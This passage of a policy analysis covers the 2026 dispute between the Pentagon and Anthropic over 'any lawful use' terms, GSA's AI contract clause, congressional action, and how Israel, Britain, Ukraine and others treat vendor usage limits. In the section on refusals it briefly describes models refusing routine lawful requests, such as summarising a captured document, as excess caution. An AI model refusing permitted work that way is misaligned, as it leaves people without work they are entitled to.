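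The Pentagon's use of Mythos is harder to reconcile with its security argument. A buyer that seriously feared manipulation by Anthropic would be especially careful with a tool that searches its networks for weaknesses, since a corrupted version could hide a flaw or reveal it to someone else. Officials may have judged the benefit worth the risk, or kept the model away from sensitive systems, but either explanation would suggest that the risk was manageable.

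The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly has an arrangement with Anthropic that does not include the "any lawful use" clause, though this is unconfirmed. If it is true, one of the department's own agencies accepted terms that Hegseth had rejected, and the clause is less of a fixed condition than his January memo made it. The arrangement might also resemble the offer that Anthropic made for the NSA on 27 February. It would not be an exception to the clause, however, if the NSA was only running down an old agreement during the six-month phase-out.

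Claude's slow removal is a second possible sign of a capability lead. The Pentagon used it for more than seven months after Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk. But the Pentagon may have kept Claude because it was better than its rivals or because it was hard to disconnect, and Kahn's explanation mainly supports the second reason. The department eventually removed Claude from military operations. Any lead it had gave Anthropic some extra months, during which its rivals gained approvals and experience on classified systems.

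### Anthropic's standing at the end of the year

Hegseth wrote in June that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever". By the autumn other parts of the administration were friendlier, and *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described some disagreement within it about the company. The Pentagon official was responding to remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had restricted Anthropic's exports three months earlier.

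President Trump attacked Amodei online in September as a "perfect little angel", but in the last days of the month he met him twice at the White House and called him "great" and "fantastic" in front of reporters. Anthropic's new discount agreement with the General Services Administration followed in October.

Anthropic did not assume the improvement would last. It warned investors that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy. If Judge Lin was right that officials had punished it for its public criticism, doing so was a considerable risk to take shortly before selling shares.

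Michael's remarks on 20 November confirmed that the Pentagon had not softened its position. Anthropic's shares had closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and were at about $87.63 before the market opened on the second day. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained about the timing of the remarks and said the administration should coordinate its messages better. The price had already fallen well below its first-day high of $115.10 before Michael spoke, so his remarks can't have caused the whole decline and may not have contributed to it.

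His complaint that Anthropic forbids battlefield management is also hard to reconcile with officers' months of using Claude in Maven. On the night of the break, Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic accepted "98% or 99%" of the uses the Pentagon wanted (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). That percentage is his own guess, and the remaining uses could include the ones the Pentagon cares about most.

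The designation did not weaken after Trump began to praise Amodei, which suggests that the Pentagon's own objections to Anthropic and its terms, rather than the president's hostility, were the main reason it stayed in place. Another possible explanation is that the government would have found it awkward to withdraw the designation while Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still before the D.C. Circuit and government lawyers were defending the designation as necessary for national security.

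## Whether permissive terms became the rule in the United States, 2026

The Pentagon kept objecting to Anthropic's terms after President Trump had warmed to the company. By then eight other companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their products on its classified networks. Critics of those agreements worry that once several vendors accept a term, the Pentagon can treat it as standard, and a later vendor that wants something stricter has to explain why it can't do what its rivals did. Hegseth had already made this point to Anthropic, telling the company that the department's other vendors had never raised such concerns.

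If the argument is right, permissive terms should appear even where nobody negotiated them. They could spread through contract templates, requirements that main contractors pass to subcontractors, vendors' published policies, and models trained to refuse less. In 2026 they clearly took hold in the Pentagon's own deals with AI companies, but there is much less evidence that they spread further. In civilian procurement, the government proposed a similar term and then withdrew it.

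### The Pentagon's missing template

Hegseth's January memo gave his officials until 8 July to make an "any lawful use" clause standard in the department's contracts for AI services. It is doubtful that they met it. A legal commentary on LexBlog, apparently from early in the year, described the language as "not yet publicly released", and the department does not seem to have published it since. Officials may, however, be using an unpublished text. The eight companies had also agreed to lawful use by 1 May, two months before the deadline. The parties to an other transaction agreement negotiate every term, so they do not need a standard clause.

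A template matters more for ordinary purchases, where contracting officers copy standard clauses from contract to contract. The Pentagon showed in October that it could write one when it issued guidance on politically neutral AI that included wording for solicitations and contracts. According to MeriTalk, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's output seems to break the neutrality rules, and the department can treat a failure to fix the problem as a breach of a material term. The policy is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording to the purchase.

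The guidance also lets buyers ask for a vendor's acceptable use policy, which suggests that the January memo did not make those policies irrelevant. However, officials may want to see the policies so they can look for restrictions to remove.

### The civilian clause that lost its licence

The General Services Administration (GSA) came closest to making the Pentagon's demand a general rule. In early March, a week after the break with Anthropic, it proposed a clause that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a company's AI for all legal purposes. Reuters' *US draws up strict AI guidelines amid Anthropic clash, FT reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the draft mirrored measures the Pentagon was considering for military contracts.

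GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to put the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. The clause would also have stopped contractors from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of their own discretionary policies, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), and it would have overridden a seller's commercial terms even where the government had already agreed to them. Together, these provisions would have cancelled most usage restrictions for civilian agencies and made many of the refusals trained into models a breach of contract.

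GSA then revised the clause twice.

| | March draft | June revision | Final clause, in force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's right to use the model | Irrevocable, for any lawful government purpose | Limited to the purposes and scope of work in the contract | No reported return to the March licence |
| Company terms that conflict with the clause | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
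| Political neutrality | No partisan or ideological judgements in outputs | Detailed duties to be truthful and neutral | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Subcontractors | The contractor answers for any AI provider it uses | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties pass to AI subcontractors that handle government data |

The June revision limited the government to a model's "commercially available features", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). So an agency would presumably get the model with its ordinary refusals. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) lists three changes to the intellectual property terms after June. On balance they favour contractors, and none restores the March licence.

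The final clause still takes precedence over any conflicting company policy or terms of service, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But most of the clause protects government data, and a vendor's ban on surveillance does not conflict with a duty to encrypt files. Usage restrictions will probably survive unless GSA restores the lawful-use licence, in which case the precedence rule would override every vendor's policy. GSA could still do so, because it issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations and must now go through formal rulemaking, with public comment.

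Industry objections seem to have caused GSA's retreat, but companies may not have been defending limits on use. The March draft also banned AI components made or controlled outside the United States, a requirement few companies could have met. In comments on the June version, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia complained about the neutrality rules and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA may have dropped the lawful-use licence only because it was part of a draft that asked for too much.

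The Pentagon's term did not become standard across the government. GSA also changed its treatment of Anthropic. In March it cancelled the agreement that had made Claude available to all three branches of government. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's procurement service, told Reuters that keeping a business relationship with the company would be "dangerous to our nation". Seven months later, GSA signed a new discount agreement with Anthropic.

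### What main contractors pass down

A contractor that promises the Pentagon any lawful use of its software can't keep the promise unless the company supplying its AI model allows the same. Palantir, for example, agreed to Anthropic's defence policy to sell Claude, and it could not have honoured both that policy and an "any lawful use" clause. Contractors now have a reason to choose models without usage limits or to ask developers to remove such limits, which could affect developers that have never dealt with the Pentagon.

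It is hard to tell how often this happens because, as Tillipman points out, a separate commercial agreement between the developer and the contractor may govern how the military uses a model, and those agreements are usually private. The Pentagon did ask Anthropic to allow all lawful uses by defence contractors and subcontractors as well as by the military itself.

The requirements that outsiders can see do not make suppliers permit more uses of their AI. GSA's final clause makes contractors pass down duties to protect government data and to report security incidents within 72 hours. Contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model to satisfy a foreign government, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The Pentagon's October guidance extends its neutrality rules to subcontractors. The clause and the guidance show that the government can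 send AI rules down a supply chain when it wants to.

The Anthropic designation also affects companies further down the supply chain, because contractors may have to find and remove Claude from their defence work. A supplier choosing a model could conclude that a vendor that limits how its model is used is a risky partner, which would spread permissive terms even without a clause requiring them.

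### Published policies and refusals

The four big loosenings of vendor policy described earlier happened between January 2024 and February 2025, well before the Pentagon's demand. It is unclear whether any large vendor rewrote its published usage policy after February 2026 to match the clause. None needed to, because a vendor can sign a permissive contract with one customer without changing its public terms, much as Anthropic had a separate policy for Claude Gov.

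Anyone who relies on companies' public policies will therefore probably overestimate the limits on what the military may do with a model. But the best-documented change after February, OpenAI's contract amendment, moved towards stricter terms.

Most of the evidence on refusals is about what the Pentagon wanted, such as the "minimal refusal rates" it proposed to OpenAI, or what vendors agreed to change. None of it measures how often a military model refuses requests or identifies which requests it refuses.

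A lower refusal rate would also be ambiguous evidence of permissive terms. Anthropic says Claude Gov already refused classified material less often while both disputed limits were in force. A model that won't summarise a captured document because it mentions explosives hinders an intelligence analyst, and a safety-focused vendor has as much reason as any other to fix that.

A useful test would compare how often each vendor's public and military models refuse the same lawful requests, in versions from before and after January 2026. It would count refusals of routine requests separately from refusals of disputed ones, such as assembling a profile of an American from purchased data. If refusals fell only for routine requests, the vendors had mostly removed excess caution. A fall in refusals of disputed requests would suggest that the permissive terms had changed the models' behaviour. Independent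 researchers can't test models inside classified networks, so the vendors or the government would have to run the test.

### Who sets the norm

The Pentagon pushed for permissive terms first, although the vendors that accepted them are usually blamed for making them the norm. It made its demand in autumn 2025, and the earliest known classified deal on those terms followed in February. The vendors contributed mainly by showing that a large AI company could accept the terms and keep its customers and staff. If all four labs had refused, the Pentagon would have had to relax its demand, give up the leading models or rely on open-weight ones.

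The punishment of Anthropic also helped permissive terms spread. In March one of the company's lawyers told the court that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts, according to Axios. He was arguing for emergency relief, so he had reason to stress the losses, and customers who asked to pause may well stay. Still, executives at other AI companies could see that refusing the Pentagon might cost a company far more than its Pentagon contract.

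OpenAI tried to set a somewhat stricter standard by asking the government to offer every lab the same terms. Google then signed a weaker contract, so OpenAI's terms did not become a minimum even for the next big deal. This looks like the downward pressure that critics predicted, although Google may simply have asked for less.

The GSA case suggests that vendors can defeat a buyer's standard when many of them object at once. GSA published its drafts and asked for comments, and US competition law generally protects companies that lobby the government together. The Pentagon negotiated with each lab separately and in private, and a joint refusal to sell would have exposed the labs to the antitrust risks described earlier. These procedures may explain the different outcomes better than how strongly the vendors felt about either clause.

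### "Regulation by contract"

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract". The rules on how the military may use AI for surveillance or targeting increasingly come from agreements with individual companies. These agreements bind only the parties that sign them. The public does not debate them, and the parties can change them in a few days, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did. The administration is also removing procurement rules that no statute requires, so more depends on what each company can negotiate.

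Tillipman also thinks contracts are hard to enforce against the government. Under an ordinary government contract, a company that disagrees with its customer usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. A vendor might not even be able to withdraw. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep using it until a replacement was ready.

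Her criticism applies to strict terms as much as to permissive ones. Anthropic's two limits were also private rules that no legislature had approved, and they stopped protecting anyone once the Pentagon changed supplier.

Defenders of the clause reply that a contract does not change the law, and that the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the law of war bind officials whatever a vendor has signed. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding, describes the Pentagon's position this way in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026). On that view, the government is responsible for obeying the law, and legal compliance does not need to be built into a vendor's code.

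The main existing rule for weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review some autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) reports that the directive shapes contract requirements even where a solicitation has no AI clause. If so, OpenAI gave up little by tying its limit on autonomous weapons to rules of this kind.

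The directive offers less protection than this reply suggests. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and people can disagree about what level of judgement is appropriate. It is department policy, so Pentagon leaders can change it without asking Congress. It also covers only weapon systems, so a language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve probably falls outside most of it, however quickly the officer approves them.

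The directive also does not cover purchased data on Americans, the issue that apparently ended the talks with Anthropic. The argument that contracts only apply existing law is much weaker for this data, because existing law allows much of what Anthropic objected to. Tillipman agrees that the law binds the government independently of any contract, but she objects that private negotiation now decides how the law applies to new AI capabilities.

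Castro takes a middle position. He notes that contractors in fields such as aerospace routinely set operating limits on their products, and he thinks built-in safeguards could back up the Pentagon's own checks, but he doesn't want companies to have the final say. He writes that guardrails a buyer can remove through contract pressure "will be treated as negotiable", and that vendors may weaken them to stay eligible or leave the federal market.

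### Pressure from employees

OpenAI's amendment of 2 March is the best evidence that outside pressure can tighten a military contract. Tillipman credits it partly to the open letter from OpenAI and Google employees and partly to the customer boycott. The employees did not gain a say over how the military uses the models, and Sam Altman told OpenAI staff at a meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

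Employee protests in 2018 ended Google's work on Project Maven, but the company agreed to the classified deal in April even though its staff had signed the same letter.

Resignations can also remove the people most likely to object. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon official whose team had warned about Grok, resigned in February.

The September ruling against Anthropic may make this kind of pressure harder to organise. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If they keep quiet, employees and customers will often hear about a disputed term only after the contractor has accepted it.

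### What Congress had done by December

The annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), is the obvious place to write the disputed limits into law, and in April several groups hoped to use it. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a "five-second rule" to give a person at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's proposed action, because an operator with less time may approve whatever appears. The group also wanted Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, asked for better testing and more openness about companies' dealings with the Pentagon.

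The House passed its version of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It would create a programme to identify and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The version that left committee in June also had a framework for putting new AI models into use faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. That framework is close to what Hegseth wanted in January.

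The Senate committee's bill would let the department set up a separate combatant command for autonomous systems. It would also have the department build a common system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

The provisions that drew attention would speed up military AI and record some of its failures, but they include neither of the limits that Anthropic defended. Defence bills run to many hundreds of pages, so a provision on surveillance or autonomy could have gone unreported, though a firm ban on either would probably have been widely covered.

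The bill was still unfinished on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and lawmakers of both parties were trying to add controls on AI chip sales to China. Senate Democrats had blocked debate in July over the level of funding and Trump's military actions involving Iran. In November, Senator Tim Kaine said that the bill and the defence budget would "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

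Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. They have promised close oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracting, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). That makes Senator Warren more likely to get answers about the classified agreements, but Congress won't necessarily side with vendors. Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) notes that both chambers' bills include measures to help the military repair its equipment without depending on the manufacturer. Members of both parties evidently share some of the Pentagon's dislike of suppliers who keep control of what they have sold.

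### What the terms permit and what the military does

An "any lawful use" clause gives officials more freedom, but does not show that they have used that freedom. There appears to be no confirmed case of the Pentagon using one of these models to run a fully autonomous weapon or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Strict terms do not necessarily mean restraint either. Analysts were using Claude to identify possible targets in Iran while its two limits were in force.

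Records of how officials use the models would help more than further contract language. GSA's final clause requires covered models to provide civilian agencies with commercially reasonable means of human oversight and traceability. A model that works through intermediate steps must also keep an audit trail of the steps it records, according to MeriTalk. The House's incident programme might produce similar records for the Pentagon if it survives in the final act. But the Pentagon would collect these reports about itself, so the public would probably see them only if Congress required their publication.

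## How other governments have handled vendor limits, 2021 to 2026

Israel's government asked for unrestricted use of its suppliers' technology almost five years before Hegseth did. Its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, known as Nimbus, reportedly stops both companies from restricting what the state does with their services. It is unclear how many other governments make this demand, or whether it decides who wins their contracts.

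### Israel's Nimbus contract

Under Project Nimbus, Israeli ministries, security agencies and military units move their data to commercial cloud servers and can use the AI services there. The Defence Ministry and the army are partners, according to the Government Procurement Administration's *Nimbus Tender*. Amazon Web Services and Google won the tender over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM in April 2021, and by late May they had signed a deal worth more than $1 billion, as Scheer reported in *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google* (2021).

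Officials spoke openly about some of their demands. At a press briefing quoted in Communications Today, reporters asked Zviel Ganz, a Finance Ministry lawyer, whether the companies could decide to shut down their services. "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no," he said, adding that they could not deny service to particular government bodies either. Boaz Maoz, who ran Google Cloud in Israel, said in Orbach's interview *Only the State of Israel will decide* (2021) that Israel alone would determine what happened to its information, and that Google would "honor every word in the contract" even if its employees objected.

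The Israeli government also published a 63-page overview of the Project Nimbus contract. According to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), "Adjusted Terms of Service" replace the companies' own terms, and the government may "make any use of any service" in a supplier's catalogue. The Finance Ministry calls the adjusted terms confidential, so they might preserve some of Google's limits. Google says ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its ordinary terms and acceptable use policy, but it would not discuss the overview's wording.

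The most serious claims depend on leaked Finance Ministry papers that The Guardian obtained, including a final version of the contract. The Guardian investigated with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, and The Wire republished their report. According to their report, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaks their terms of service, and would face heavy financial penalties if they did. The government must still obey Israeli law, respect copyright and not resell the technology. Apart from the copyright and resale conditions, this amounts to an "any lawful use" clause. Google declined to say which demands it had accepted, and the ministry would not confirm the terms.

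In a leaked email of December 2020, before Google won the Nimbus contract, one of its lawyers warned executives that the company would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", which the government could then change on its own. Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or abusive surveillance was still in force, but if the leaked terms are accurate, the company gave up much of its power to enforce any such limit on this customer when it signed. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff in October 2024 that Nimbus was not designed for sensitive military work and that the usual policies applied.

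### Why Microsoft lost

According to The Wire, the winners' willingness to accept the conditions was "reportedly" part of why they beat Microsoft. The article does not attribute this to a named person or identify a term that Microsoft refused.

Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* (2021) reports other explanations from people in the Israeli industry. Some thought Microsoft had assumed it would win and had not worked seriously on its bid, while others blamed its long-running arguments with the government over software licences. Microsoft and Oracle campaigned to change the result, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu by telephone. Microsoft evidently still wanted the work, though perhaps on different terms.

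Oracle's legal challenge suggests that the tender may have been less rigid than the leaked papers imply. According to Orbach, Oracle claimed that Amazon, the biggest winner, had filed late and had included a forbidden disclaimer that let it alter its offer if its services changed. Even if Oracle was right, the government could have tolerated the disclaimer and still refused any usage restriction, because a right to change a product range does not limit how the army uses it.

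Nimbus is good evidence that a government other than the United States made permissive terms a condition of defence-related work. The evidence that those terms decided the winner is weak, because Oracle and IBM also lost and nobody has shown that either insisted on limits.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of services in 2025

Microsoft kept supplying the Israeli military under separate contracts and in 2025 enforced a limit in one of them. On 6 August The Guardian reported that a military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone call recordings obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. In a statement updated on 15 August, Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibited this and that it had asked the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

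Six weeks later Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's Defence Ministry. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. They had searched Microsoft's own accounts, emails and documents but had not opened the customer's files, because the company promises its customers privacy. Smith thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have accessed.

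Microsoft is a rare example of a vendor that enforced a usage restriction against a military customer. It could do so because, unlike Anthropic, it controlled the servers. But it learned of the forbidden surveillance from journalists, so controlling the servers was not enough to detect it.

The surveillance may have continued after the withdrawal, with the data moved to another supplier. Unnamed intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon's platform. If it did, a supplier with a limit lost work to one that had reportedly given up its limits by contract, as critics of military procurement predict. However, the sources described only a plan, and Amazon says it cannot see what its customers run on its servers.

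The two Nimbus suppliers did not follow Microsoft's example. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained in April in *Google and Amazon* (2026) that neither company had taken meaningful action over the contract and that Amazon had ignored its letters. EFF had been campaigning on the issue since 2024 and is not a neutral judge of what counts as meaningful. One simple explanation for the suppliers' choice is that, under the leaked terms, cutting Israel off would break their contract.

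Microsoft also seems to have lost little in September 2025, since Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. According to the sources, the Israeli military responded by looking for another host. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon was entitled to do the same. Nothing in these accounts resembles the supply chain risk designation.

Israel may have been as intolerant of refusal as the Pentagon but less able to punish it. It depends on foreign cloud companies, and Microsoft could easily survive without Israel's business. The officials who drafted the Nimbus contract worried that a foreign court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might lead a supplier to cut Israel off. They also reportedly required Google and Amazon to reveal secret foreign orders for Israeli data through coded payments. A payment of 1,000 shekels would indicate an order from the United States, whose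 dialling code is 1. Both companies deny evading their legal obligations.

Pentagon officials similarly worried about a vendor interfering in an operation, so more than one administration has wanted to act without needing a supplier's consent.

### Britain and Ukraine

British policy focuses more on how well an AI system works than on what its vendor permits. According to Goussac and Boulanin, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 requires "ambitious, safe and responsible" practices in every defence project that includes AI. Each part of the ministry has named a senior officer to make sure its processes follow the department's AI principles. In November 2025 the ministry launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, built with the British company Advai, to compare models against its own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

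A vendor that had worked hard on reliability should do well in the Arena. Banning autonomous weapons in its licence would not improve its results, because none of the four benchmarks measures what a licence allows. The ministry could demand both thorough testing and unrestricted use from the same supplier.

Britain is also trying to buy faster. Its 2024 procurement model limits digital programmes to three years and encourages teams to field a basic version early and improve it later. Goussac and Boulanin note that the model includes no guidance on how the commitment to responsible AI should affect a purchase. The question could come up soon with the ministry's planned purchase of a "digital targeting web", which a company whose terms excluded targeting could hardly supply. The ministry wants the system by 2027 to cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes.

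Ukraine has something closer to an entry test for vendors. Brave1, a state initiative set up in April 2023, runs an online market where military units choose from more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and surveillance software. Before Brave1 funds or lists a product, the product must reportedly go through a legal and ethical review covering Ukrainian law, the law of war and NATO-compatible standards. Few details of the review are public, so it is unclear whether it has ever kept a product out.

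Russian jamming breaks the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukraine uses drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own. If a maker prohibited that function, units would presumably pick another drone from the catalogue. Such prohibitions may be rare, because a company that builds attack drones for Ukraine has little reason to ban attacks. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose rules for AI in defence, because it wants developers to move quickly.

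Neither case study mentions a company that won or lost work over its usage restrictions. This is not good evidence that Britain or Ukraine would accept such restrictions, because many of the products involved are purpose-built military systems. The American dispute began when the Pentagon bought general-purpose models from companies that already had rules for the public.

### European commitments and legal review

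European institutions have published many principles for military AI. France issued its own in 2019, the European Parliament adopted guidelines in 2021, and a summit in Paris in February 2025 produced a declaration on keeping human control over weapons that use AI. These documents set out how governments should behave, but they do not show whether a ministry would sign a contract containing a vendor's ban on some lawful use. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states that are adapting their procurement apply such commitments in practice. The terms of purchases by European Union states, and any bids they rejected over those terms, would be much better evidence.

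International law also imposes one firm duty on states when they buy weapons. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies only to states that have joined the protocol.

This rule is hard to apply to AI because the protocol does not define "new", "weapon" or "means or method of warfare". A supplier may update its model every few months, and lawyers can disagree about which updates count as new and need another review. A language model that sorts intelligence reports might fall outside the review even if an officer uses its output to choose a target.

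Article 36 also gives a vendor's limits no special standing. The review concerns what the law forbids, while Anthropic's two limits mattered mainly for lawful uses. A government could conduct every review faithfully and still insist that vendors allow any lawful use.

### Making safety count in a bid

Governments could use the same buying power to reward safer products. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company and a German reserve officer, argues this in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). She proposes that buyers turn the law of war into requirements they can check, and exclude any product that fails them. The remaining bidders would earn points for qualities such as robustness, traceability and ease of auditing. The contract would require the winner to submit to new legal reviews and make adjustments when its system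 changed significantly.

Suppose two vendors pass the legal requirements and the buyer scores them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Capability (out of 60) | Price (out of 20) | Safety (out of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor C | 48 | 14 | 18 | 80 |
| Vendor D | 54 | 16 | 6 | 76 |

C wins by four points. Without the safety column, D would win by 70 to 62, and C's spending on testing would have been a commercial mistake. Allenhöfer expects companies to keep spending on testing only if governments consistently reward it. She argues that if several large buyers used similar criteria, manufacturers might build to those standards everywhere.

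Her proposal would reward C for a dependable product, but not for limits on its use. If C also banned using the product for surveillance, the buyer might give it a lower score for capability.

The proposal also depends on buyers being able to check suppliers' claims. Goussac and Boulanin warn that tests of machine-learning systems are expensive and cannot cover every situation in which soldiers might use them. A ministry without its own testers might reward the bidder with the best paperwork. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states keep or oversee an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims, and publish expectations such as acceptable error rates and testing protocols. Allenhöfer does not cite a tender in which safety criteria of this kind changed which bidder won.

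The Pentagon's responsible AI strategy of June 2022 called for similar standard contract language, covering independent testing, performance monitoring, and remedies when a product could not be used in keeping with the department's ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin do not connect this plan with any contract award. The department, then under a different administration, wanted its standard AI terms to make suppliers prove that their products were safe, whereas Hegseth's order of January 2026 concerned removing suppliers' restrictions.

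The two kinds of clause are compatible. The hurry to buy military AI predates Hegseth. In August 2023, under President Biden, the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Officials said it would follow the department's rules on testing and ethics. Goussac and Boulanin say it is unclear how those rules could work on such a short timetable.

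### China

China would be a valuable comparison because its government has great power over its companies and has made military AI a priority. In 2017 Xi Jinping promised to speed up the "intelligentisation" of the armed forces, but that promise does not show on what terms the army buys models. DeepSeek's public terms had no weapons provisions in late 2025, and military-linked researchers have adapted Llama. Neither fact shows what happens when a Chinese company refuses the army's demands.

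The most useful evidence would be a documented refusal by a company, along with a record of what it lost afterwards. A long period without a documented refusal would be hard to interpret, because developers would stay quiet whether they agreed with the army or feared it.
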